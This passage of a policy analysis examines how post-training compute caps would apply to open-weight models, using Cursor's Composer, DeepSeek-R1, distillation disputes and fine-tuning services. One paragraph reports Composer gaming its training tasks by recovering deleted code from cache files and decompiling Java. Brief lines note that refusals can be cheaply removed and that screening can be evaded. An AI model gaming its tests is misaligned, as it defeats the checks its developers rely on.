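The uncertainty does not change the result under the MIRI draft, since even 4×10²⁴ FLOP is more than forty times the cap and above the draft's ceiling for training a new model. The European result is also fairly safe, because the test and Robinson's statement are both ratios and the size of the base cancels out. If Cursor did half as much arithmetic as its chip time suggests, it would still have used four and a half times the threshold. The Commission said in 2025 that it expected few modifications to reach the threshold, and within a year Cursor had exceeded it by a wide margin.

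Cursor's extra training may also have moved the model into the EU's top category. Kimi K2.5, at roughly 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, is below that category's threshold of 10²⁵. The combined total for Composer 2 is above it on most of these estimates, though not on the lowest. The total counted under California's SB 53 is far below that law's threshold, so the law would not cover one of the largest known modifications of an open model.

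The MIRI draft leaves open whether the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning counts toward its limit. Cassano thinks an efficient system needs one chip generating answers for every three training, which makes generation a quarter of the total. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which hosted Cursor's answer generation, said in the same interview that generation conventionally gets two thirds. Leaving generation out would not bring Composer 2 under the limit, but it matters a great deal for smaller runs.

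### What further scaling bought

Composer 2.5, like Composer 2, was built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor states on its product page that 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5 went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning. That is 5.7 times the base model's 15% share. On the same assumptions as before, Cursor used 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP, nearly double what it used for Composer 2.

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
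|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| CursorBench 3.1 (harder tasks) | 52.2 | 63.2 |

A second large round of training on the same open weights still produced gains of 6 to 11 points. Besides the extra compute, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits a new way of giving feedback. When the model made a mistake in the middle of a long session, such as calling a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a hint at that point and trained the model to behave as it would have with the hint. A single score at the end of hundreds of steps gives little information about which step went wrong.

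Composer 2.5 also did well in tests that Cursor did not design. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 63 on an index of coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, both in their makers' own tools at high settings. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, about a tenth of the $4.14 for Opus 4.7. Cursor's post-training had brought another developer's open model within a few points of the best closed coding systems.

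Besides compute, Cursor needed researchers, virtual machines and training tasks. Its research team for Composer 2 had 54 people, and each cluster ran hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines so that the model could practise on working codebases. Cursor had to keep adding harder tasks because the model started getting most of the existing ones right during training. Composer 2.5 used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. For one type of task, Cursor had a model delete a feature from a working program, then trained Composer to rebuild it, using the program's tests to grade the result.

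The model cheated on some of these tasks. In one case it recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring software. Any group attempting a large run has to put effort into this sort of problem, or it pays for compute that teaches the model to exploit its tests.

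Cursor started from an open model because, Cassano explained, building up from pre-training would have taken much longer to produce anything users could try. Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, which bought the company in 2026 for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. The firms best able to afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on someone else's weights may soon no longer need those weights. For a company with less money, or one that a treaty bars from pre-training, open weights would be the only way to reach this level.

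### DeepSeek-R1 and the 10²³ line

DeepSeek-R1 is a better test of where the MIRI draft puts its ceiling, because it reached near-frontier reasoning in January 2025 with a far smaller run. The version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published that September reports that DeepSeek used about 147,000 H800 chip-hours, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of $294,000. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but about the same 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second.

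The table below converts DeepSeek's breakdown of the hours into FLOP. The last column assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, the simple assumption that Thomson Reuters mentions.

| Part of the work | Chip-hours | FLOP at full speed | FLOP at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a trial model trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | 3.6×10²³ | 1.1×10²³ |
| Preparing fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 1.8×10²² | 5×10²¹ |
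| R1 itself | 41,000 | 1.5×10²³ | 4.4×10²² |
| **Total** | **147,000** | **5.3×10²³** | **1.6×10²³** |

At 30% utilisation, R1-Zero is just above the cap and R1 is well below it. At full utilisation, both are above it. If inspectors excluded the compute used to generate answers, and generation took two thirds of the chips, R1-Zero would fall to about 4×10²² FLOP and become legal with approval. R1's total also depends on whether it includes R1-Zero's compute, since DeepSeek used that trial model to help prepare R1's training data.

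DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained. During this training, the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. All the post-training, including R1-Zero, took around 4% of the total compute that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1.

The MIRI draft's cap of 10²³ FLOP is therefore almost exactly the compute used to train R1, the model that made open reasoning models famous. That is about 93,000 hours on an H100 at 30% utilisation, or about $185,000 at DeepSeek's rental price. If post-training methods have since improved at close to the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues assume for AI methods in general, someone could now repeat R1's training with compute comfortably below the cap.

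Repeating it would be of limited use, however, because developers now do this kind of reinforcement learning before they publish their models. Someone who downloads Kimi K2.5 gets the reasoning ability for free. The jump from 16% to over 70% was possible because DeepSeek-V3-Base had never had such training.

### Very small runs

Even much smaller runs can raise scores sharply. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At full speed, the chips would have performed 2.5×10¹⁹ FLOP in that time, one four-hundredth of the level below which the MIRI draft does not restrict modifiers. Renting them would have cost less than $20 at DeepSeek's price.

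The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% with training. It reached 56.7% when the team also forced the model to reason for longer before answering, which uses more compute per question but no further training. On GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, the training and longer reasoning together raised the score from 49.0% to 59.6%. The AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than three percentage points and the exact gain is uncertain. The improvement on GPQA suggests that the AIME gain was not just luck or memorised contest answers.

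Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model, repeatedly on a single problem (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, 2025). Its score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. One problem cannot teach the mathematics needed to solve hundreds of different ones, so the model must already have had most of that ability but used it badly.

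Cassano offers an explanation that fits, though he calls it an unsupported personal theory. In his account, a model trained on the whole internet has seen mathematics written by both experts and confused students, and could imitate either. A little reinforcement learning makes it imitate the experts. He describes two phases in training, a short one in which the model gets much better quickly and a longer one in which each improvement takes a lot of compute.

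Adapters make small runs easier mainly by saving memory, which reduces the hardware a modifier needs. The chips still have to pass each example through the whole frozen model. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab estimated that training an adapter takes about two thirds as many FLOP as full fine-tuning. They found that adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and on small to medium-sized sets of examples, and fell behind only when the data held more information than the adapter could store. A cap measured in FLOP would therefore treat the two methods almost alike.

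### More ability or more reliability

These small runs have added to a dispute about reinforcement learning itself. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving each many attempts at a problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. The researchers concluded that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and may even narrow the range of solutions it tries.

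One objection is that scoring only the final answer can credit bad reasoning. In mathematics a model can reach the right number through faulty steps, and a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes do so by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning as well as the answer and found that the trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tested.

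Cursor's researchers replied with evidence from a much larger run, in which Composer 2's average performance and its best result out of several attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning. They take this to mean that training widened the set of problems the model could solve in their setting. The result is weaker evidence if they allowed only a few attempts, since Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook the reinforcement-trained ones only when given more. Cursor had also trained the model on a great deal of new material about code beforehand, which reinforcement learning could then draw on. Cassano himself describes that earlier training as widening what the model might produce and reinforcement learning as sharpening it.

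The dispute matters for a cap on post-training because repeated attempts can sometimes replace training. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a released model gets each step right 95% of the time. It completes the whole task in about 8% of attempts. If further training raises the rate per step to 99%, it completes the task in about 60% of attempts. Somebody who is not allowed to train the model can instead run the released version 20 times and have about an 80% chance of at least one success.

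That works only when successes are easy to recognise and failures do little harm. An attacker testing an exploit on his own copy of a program can keep trying until it works. An agent negotiating a contract or working inside a live system may get only one chance, so the trained model's reliability matters far more there. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about what reinforcement learning does, limiting it would still hold back systems that have to work unsupervised, and would do less to prevent misuse where a computer can check the result. To address that kind of misuse, a government would have to consider how much compute people use to run models, which a cap on training does not limit.

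### Narrow training and general ability

Composer 2 is specialized for coding. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said it would not help anyone do their taxes or write poems, The Decoder reports. Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with a fixed number of bits, and says Cursor wants all of those bits used for software engineering in its own product. Cursor published only coding results, so it is hard to tell how much of Kimi K2.5's general ability Composer 2 lost.

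Other evidence suggests that training a model in one area doesn't always weaken its other abilities, and can improve them. Moonshot tested Kimi K2.5 on text before and after reinforcement learning on visual tasks, such as counting objects and reading charts. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 84.7% to 86.4%, and its GPQA score rose from 84.3% to 86.4%. These gains are modest, and Moonshot measured them itself.

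*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect with mathematics problems. The researchers first trained a model on 12,000 problems, then continued training on harder problems made by combining pairs of them. Compared with the model after the first round, the AIME score improved by 9.7% and the MMLU-Pro score by 5.2%, although MMLU-Pro covers many subjects besides mathematics. Combining three problems at a time brought a further average gain of 2.0%. Since the harder problems were made from existing ones, the result suggests that a shortage of good training tasks limits post-training less than one might expect.

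Neither result shows that a modifier could turn a mediocre open model into a good general one by training it on a single subject. Gains outside the trained subject were a few points, while Composer 2 gained 25 points in its own field. A modifier who wants broad gains probably has to pay for broad training, as the original developers do.

The large gains are narrow, but this does little to reduce the danger, because software engineering is one of the fields that matter most for both hacking and AI research. Cursor's commercial aim was harmless, but someone with the same budget could have built the training tasks around finding security flaws.

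### Which gains need large runs

A cap at 10²³ FLOP would not prevent anyone from changing how a model behaves. Changing a model's values, removing its refusals or drawing out abilities it gained in pre-training takes between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP and costs from a few dollars to a few thousand. A cap low enough to catch such jobs would apply to a single chip running for an afternoon.

The cap would constrain a modifier who wants to teach a model a large body of new material and make it reliable over long, complicated tasks. Composer 2 and 2.5, which used something like 4×10²⁴ to 3×10²⁵ FLOP, are the clearest examples. They show that such training can close most of the gap between an open model and the leading closed models in one field. Dozens of companies and most governments could afford this, but no hobbyist could. This is the strongest argument for some limit on post-training, because a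 ban on new frontier models alone would leave this route open.

There is less evidence about what a modifier could do with a budget just below the cap. Cursor's whole effort was at least forty times larger, but if Cassano is right that the early part of reinforcement learning brings the fastest gains, a small fraction of the compute may have brought a large fraction of the improvement. A safety institute could test this by training Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with 10²³ FLOP and measuring the improvement, since the model's weights and a fair amount of Cursor's method are public. At DeepSeek's price for chips, the compute would cost less than $200,000.

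## Chained runs, merged models and distillation under a compute cap

Many modifiers can train a public model in turn, each adding a little training to the version the last one published. Modifiers can also average several trained copies into one, or train a model on a stronger model's answers. The last run may then use little compute even though producing the finished model took a lot. Anyone enforcing a cap has to decide how much of the earlier compute to count.

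### Ten runs on one public model

Ten parties could each use 10²² FLOP on the same public model, each starting from the version the previous party published. Together they would use 10²³ FLOP, the MIRI draft's whole post-training allowance. The draft's articles on training have no rule for adding up such jobs. The Commission's one-third test compares a modification with the original model, so its result for a chain depends on what counts as the modification and the original.

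| Rule and base model | Runs counted separately | Runs added together |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, any existing model | Nobody needs approval | Approval needed from the second run, ban from the eleventh |
| EU one-third test, 600-million-parameter model | Nobody becomes a provider | The fifth party becomes a provider |
| EU one-third test, gpt-oss-120b | Nobody becomes a provider | Nobody becomes a provider |

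The European test can also be read as comparing each party's work with the version it downloaded, not with the first model in the chain. The threshold would then rise at every step, because each version has more training behind it than the last, and nobody in the chain would ever cross it.

The AI Act is clearer about its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, which applies to cumulative compute. One of the Act's explanatory recitals includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment in that total. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning probably counts, but that it is unclear whether small amounts do. Even if every small run counts, gpt-oss-120b would need about 510 more runs of 10²² FLOP to reach the threshold.

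Scher and colleagues did write a rule against splitting up chip clusters. People whose clusters are too small to need monitoring may not network them into larger ones or rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Negotiators could add a similar clause for training runs, but they would have to decide which runs to count together. Adding up the training done on every version of a popular model would give absurd results. By the end of 2024, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama. If each had used as little compute as the s1 experiment, the total would be about 2×10²⁴ FLOP, twenty times the cap, but no single model would have received all that training.

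A sensible count would include only the runs that led to the model in question. One developer's post-training would then not reduce the allowance of others who start from the same original release. A hospital that finds a version with 10²³ FLOP of prior post-training could start from the original release instead, with a count of zero, though it would lose the improvements others had made.

Chaining runs is slow for very large projects. Even on the lowest estimate, Cursor's work on Composer 2 would take 400 consecutive runs of 10²² FLOP, or nearly eight years at about a week per run on the largest unmonitored cluster. Ten consecutive runs would take about ten weeks and use roughly as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 did. Chains therefore weaken the cap most for projects of about R1's size.

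### Merged models

Merging combines separately trained copies of a model by doing arithmetic on their weights. In the simplest version, each merged weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the copies. Averaging ten copies of a 120-billion-parameter model takes on the order of 10¹² operations, about a ten-billionth of the compute the MIRI draft allows without approval.

The draft may not cover merging. Its definition of a training run refers to "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", and averaging models' weights is neither search nor learning in the usual sense. A project that tried thousands of ways of combining models and kept the best would fit the definition better.

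Ten parties who merge their models do not have to wait for one another, so the time limit on a chain largely disappears. The benefit is harder to predict, because averaging can keep some of what each copy learned and weaken the rest, and the merged model need not be as good as one trained on all ten sets of data in a single run. Adding up the compute of the ten runs would therefore probably overstate what the merged model gained, while counting only the merge would make the gain appear to take almost no compute. A regulator would have to test the merged model to know the real gain.

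### How distillation shrinks the student's run

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The s1 experiment was a small example, with a Google model as the teacher. A FLOP count for the student's seven chip-hours of training does not include the compute Google used to develop the teacher.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated in 2025 that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed for a comparable one by up to about ten times. They grouped distillation with two techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained agent demonstrates a task to a new one. In reincarnation, developers use earlier agents to train a new one faster. The estimate draws on these examples:

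| Example | What the developers reported |
|---|---|
| Orca, a language model taught by ChatGPT and GPT-4 | About 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| MiniMA, taught by Llama 2 | 50 times less compute than its teacher |
| TinyBERT, taught by Google's BERT | 7.5 times smaller than its teacher |
| DistilBERT, also taught by BERT | 40% smaller than its teacher |
| Kickstarting | 9.58 times fewer training steps to match an agent trained from scratch |
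| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute to match an earlier agent, 2 to 5 times less to beat it |

From these examples, Pistillo and Villalobos assume that a reused model can be about ten times smaller than its teacher, and infer that it needs about ten times less compute. This inference is the weak point, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use as many FLOP as a large one trained on less. The examples also mix size, steps and compute, and a student ten times smaller may be noticeably worse than its teacher. In a direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of two and a half times. Like their 15% figure, the tenfold estimate rests on experiments designed for other purposes, and it is best read as a rough order of magnitude from early examples.

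### The 2026 allegations

In 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI accused the company of distilling its models (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). It repeated the charge in a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic published a much more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method in general, but objected that these firms had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

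Anthropic said the companies had asked Claude questions through accounts and resellers, as customers do, and kept the answers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

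In September Anthropic reported larger numbers, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives as more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba from May to July and more than 23 million linked to Moonshot. EconoTimes notes that such figures do not measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation. They also do not show how much any particular model improved.

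On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed Anthropic's accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They named the three firms Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that all six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. A FLOP count is misleading in the same way if it leaves out the teacher model's compute.

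Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can run without an account. These errors do not refute the central charge, but the public evidence for it is mostly the accusers' own summaries.

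China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American firms use too. In a longer version of the response in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry also said that American companies have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models in their own research reports, and that their geographic restrictions are unfair contract terms. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against the Chinese companies.

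An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for a trade blacklist in 2025, as one of more than 100 firms flagged as security risks. By June 2026 the administration had not added it, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). The September advisory is mainly guidance for American AI companies on how to detect distillers and make their models' answers less useful to them.

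A rough calculation shows how little of this activity a post-training cap would register. The agencies' figures, billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, suggest something like a thousand tokens per exchange. Take a more generous 2,000, and suppose that a developer trained a model like Qwen3.5-397B once on all 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba. By the formula used earlier for that model, which has 17 billion active parameters, this gives

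6 × 1.7×10¹⁰ × 3×10¹¹ ≈ 3×10²² FLOP

Under the MIRI draft, a developer could do that with approval. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report would take about 3×10²¹ FLOP, which would need no approval. The estimate for the 151 million exchanges would reach the cap only if they averaged about 6,500 tokens each, which is possible for long coding sessions.

### What the remedies would ask of a modifier

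Cursor is a good test of the remedies. Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2, and the American agencies allege that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. Cursor knows what it did to the model, but its knowledge of Moonshot's earlier work is limited to public documents and whatever Moonshot chose to tell it.

**Counting lineage compute.** To total the compute in a chain, a modifier needs the FLOP used in every earlier run, which can't be determined from the weights. If an uploader kept no records, the regulator must choose a default. A default of zero would reward people who lose their records, while a default of the full 10²³ FLOP would shut out honest users of poorly documented models. Letting modifiers fall back on the developer's original release, with a post-training count of zero, avoids both problems. But the agency would still need reports on runs below 10²² FLOP, which the draft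 exempts from reporting.

A narrower rule would add up only the runs of one party, or of parties working together. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest something similar when they propose counting fine-tuning above 15% "in one instance or in the aggregate". Regulators already do this with linked hardware. A US export rule of November 2026 adds up the computing power that linked data centres provide to Chinese-headquartered companies, and requires a licence once the total passes roughly 760 H100 equivalents, by the figures in The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Adding up works better for data centres, which have identifiable owners, than for files that anyone can copy. The narrower rule would miss a chain of ten strangers who each fine-tune the previous one's model, but that seems a tolerable loss given how slowly such a chain grows.

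Pistillo and Villalobos offer two ways to count the teacher's compute. One would apply the full rules to any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, however small the student's own run. Under a cap, this could forbid a seven-chip-hour experiment like s1 as well as a campaign of 151 million exchanges. It could also apply to people who didn't know they were distilling, since web text now contains many answers written by AI models.

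The other version lowers the threshold in proportion to the compute that distillation is estimated to save. A tenfold reduction would bring the MIRI draft's post-training cap down to 10²² FLOP, the level at which approval is first required, so distillation would be unrestricted below that level and illegal above it. A modifier would only have to know whether distillation had taken place, but for Kimi and Qwen, two governments dispute whether it did. If the rules also counted a base model's teachers as teachers of every model built on it, Cursor's legal position would depend on whose account the regulator believed.

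Pistillo and Villalobos argued that regulators could cope because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They also noted that distillation takes few resources and that six people had built Orca. Their argument about regulators does not apply to a cap of 10²³ FLOP, because they counted hundreds of models already above that level.

**Recording ancestry.** A developer could publish a record with each model that lists the models it came from, the compute used in each run, and any teachers. For approved runs this would add little work, because the MIRI draft already requires developers to report their data and compute. Inspectors who read the data might also recognise another model's answers in it. A modifier with an undocumented base could only tell the next user that its history was unknown. These records would help trace responsibility, but a dishonest developer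 could leave out a teacher without anyone downstream being able to tell.

When a model's training history is missing, testing the finished model would be more informative than guessing its FLOP count. Scher and colleagues already provide for evaluating models trained with compute between the monitoring threshold and the ban. They could extend these evaluations to models with undocumented histories, so a modifier who cannot document a base model could submit it for testing instead of losing the right to train it.

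When the teacher is a closed model, its seller's logs are a better source than the student developer's records. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains that the September advisory tells companies to look for accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic claimed in October that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, though these are the company's own early results. An open-weight teacher has no seller to keep such logs. Anyone with the weights can generate training examples in private, and the draft does not clearly count the compute this uses.

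## Fine-tuning services as a point of control

A company that trains models for customers keeps records of what data each customer supplied, how long the chips ran and who paid. Nobody could recover this information from the finished weights. A government that wanted to limit post-training could require these companies to enforce the limit. How well that works depends on how much of each job the company can see, and on whether a refused customer could get the same job done elsewhere.

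### A job from upload to deployment

OpenAI's customer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* uses a small example job in which a customer wants o4-mini, a closed reasoning model, to answer questionnaires about a fictional company's security. Each answer must give a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation based on the company's written policy.

The customer uploads a file of questions, such as "Do you have a dedicated security team?", each with the right verdict and a sample explanation. When the job starts, OpenAI runs the file through automated safety screening. The customer also supplies the grader. In this example, half the score comes from a simple check that the verdict is right, and the other half from GPT-4o, which rates the explanation between 0 and 1. If the verdict is right and the explanation is rated 0.75, the answer scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

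OpenAI's system then samples several answers to each question, scores them and updates the weights. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. A typical algorithm compares each score with the average, 0.5, and makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. The system repeats this across the whole file, often several times. OpenAI warns customers that a model with a 0% success rate on a task can't improve this way.

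During training, the system saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at that point, and OpenAI keeps the three that score best on a separate set of questions. After training, the company tests the model in 13 categories of harmful content, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model, and the customer finds out which categories failed and can retrain. Once the model passes, the customer can send it requests but never receives the weights.

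These safety tests check for harmful content and do not measure ability. A model that had become much better at finding software flaws might pass in all 13 categories, unless its answers counted as illicit advice. Researchers have also shown that customers can get harmful training past automated data screening. A limit on dangerous capabilities would require capability tests of the finished model, which services don't currently run as part of a fine-tuning job.

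### What the provider can see

The table follows the same steps on a service in general, including those that let customers keep more of the work to themselves.

| Step | What the provider can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Contact and payment details, and any identity documents it asks for | Who is behind a reseller or a false name |
| Uploading data | Every prompt and reference answer | Why the customer wants the model to learn this |
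| Grading | The grader, if it runs on the provider's machines | The grader, if the customer runs it |
| Sampling and updating | The sampled answers, the token counts and the chip time | Training that the customer has done elsewhere |
| Saving a checkpoint | The weights, which it can test | Any copy the customer has downloaded |
| Deployment | Every request, if the model stays on the service | All use of a downloaded model |

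The grading step varies most between services. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a customer's custom grader as a small program on its own systems, so AWS could read the code. Fireworks AI's original managed version of reinforcement fine-tuning likewise required only a Python function that scores answers.

Fireworks now also sells a much more open-ended service, the Training API, whose general release it announced in *Own your intelligence*. The customer runs the training loop on any computer and controls the data, the reward and the environment the model practises in, while Fireworks provides the chips that generate answers and update the weights. Fireworks could read the answers and the training signal the customer sends back, but the program that produced that signal may be on a laptop in another country. A customer could reward the model for breaking into a simulated network, and Fireworks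 would have to infer this from the text passing through its machines.

Thinking Machines Lab, led by Mira Murati, takes a similar approach with its service, Tinker. Customers write an ordinary Python script for a single processor and don't have to adapt it to run on many graphics chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This simplicity is the product's main appeal, but it also means that fewer customers need the specialist staff who might otherwise notice, or object to, a dangerous project.

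### The main services in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and in July it shut out existing customers who hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning has probably ended already, because the guide lists o4-mini as the only supported model, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled o4-mini and its tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October. By mid-November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included o4-mini.

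The other services mostly train open-weight models, as the comparison shows.

| Service | Models for reinforcement fine-tuning | Can the customer take the weights? | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Apparently none since o4-mini closed | No | Screens data and tests tuned models before deployment |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's Nova 2 Lite; the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B | The guide offers use through Bedrock and no download | AWS's terms, plus the maker's own terms for some third-party models |
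| Fireworks | Open-weight models from several makers, up to about a trillion parameters or more | Yes | Bars content that Fireworks judges harmful |
| Tinker | More than 20 models, with 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters | Yes, for open-weight models | Right to monitor, no duty to; customers may not hide their identity or build competing products |

Reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock, AWS's service for using and customising models, was at first available only for Nova 2 Lite, Amazon's own closed model (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*). In February 2026 AWS added two open-weight models (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). AWS's *Fine-tune open-weight models using OpenAI-compatible APIs* lists only those two, in a single region, Oregon. Some model makers also impose their own conditions.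 For example, customers who use Anthropic's models through Bedrock must follow Anthropic's usage policy (AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*).

Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI* advertised letting customers train every parameter in models up to Kimi K2.5, the trillion-parameter base of Cursor's Composer 2. The catalogue changes often. In autumn 2026 Fireworks added Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and on 2 November it removed an older DeepSeek model from its cheapest option. Customers can copy a model to their own computer with a single command, documented in *firectl model download*. According to ConductAtlas' summary of the usage policy, Fireworks reserves the right to decide for itself what counts as "harmful or objectionable".

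The largest model on Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Thinking Machines Lab, *Models & Pricing*). Customers can merge their changes into a standalone model, download it and publish it on Hugging Face (Thinking Machines Lab, *Manage Checkpoints*). The company may review customers' data and activity automatically or by hand, but has no obligation to do so, and it may suspend accounts that break its rules (Thinking Machines Lab, *Service Terms of Use*, 2026).

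### Metering and reporting

The easiest duty to impose on a fine-tuning service is counting the FLOP each customer uses, because the service already collects the necessary data for billing. For example, Fireworks AI's billing export covers training jobs and reports tokens and accelerator-seconds (the time chips spent on the customer's work).

A regulator could use the European Commission's formula, which estimates compute from parameters and tokens, for jobs that share chips with other customers. For customers who rent dedicated chips, chip time is a more natural basis for the estimate. The two methods can give quite different totals, so the rule would need to specify one for each kind of service.

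OpenAI's guide includes the log of one step from a real job, which shows how detailed such a meter could be. The model produced about 500 answers, averaging 3,400 tokens each. Generating them took 227 seconds, updating the weights took 402 seconds and testing the model took 102 seconds. The log also records about 190,000 tokens read or written by GPT-4o as the grader. A service with records like these could include or exclude generation and grading, as the law required. But when customers run their own graders, the service has no record of the compute used for grading.

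The job had 20 steps and would have taken about four hours at that speed. OpenAI doesn't publish o4-mini's size, but with 17 billion active parameters, the same as Qwen3.5-397B, the 34 million training tokens would come to

6 × 1.7×10¹⁰ × 3.4×10⁷ ≈ 3.5×10¹⁸ FLOP

That is nearly 3,000 times less than the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft would require approval. Even a job with 50,000 examples, OpenAI's maximum, and four answers of the same length to each would use about 7×10¹⁹ FLOP per pass through the data.

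Tinker's price list also helps show how much it would cost to reach the 10²² threshold. For several of Tinker's models, the table multiplies the number of tokens given by the formula by the price of training.

| Model on Tinker | Active parameters | Price per million training tokens | Tokens in 10²² FLOP | Cost of 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 billion | $0.74 | 333 billion | $246,000 |
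| Inkling 2 Small | 17 billion | $1.50 | 98 billion | $147,000 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 17 billion | $6.60 | 98 billion | $647,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion | $4.84 | 52 billion | $252,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | $32.00 | 16 billion | $513,000 |

Tinker trains adapters, which need only about two thirds of the FLOP by the company's estimate, so the real costs would be about 50% higher. Renting H100 chips for the same computation would cost roughly $18,500, assuming $2 per chip-hour and chips running at 30% of full speed. The comparison is crude, since Tinker's price also covers convenience and probably some inefficiency. Still, a customer with a job near the threshold would have a strong reason to rent dedicated chips instead of paying by the token.

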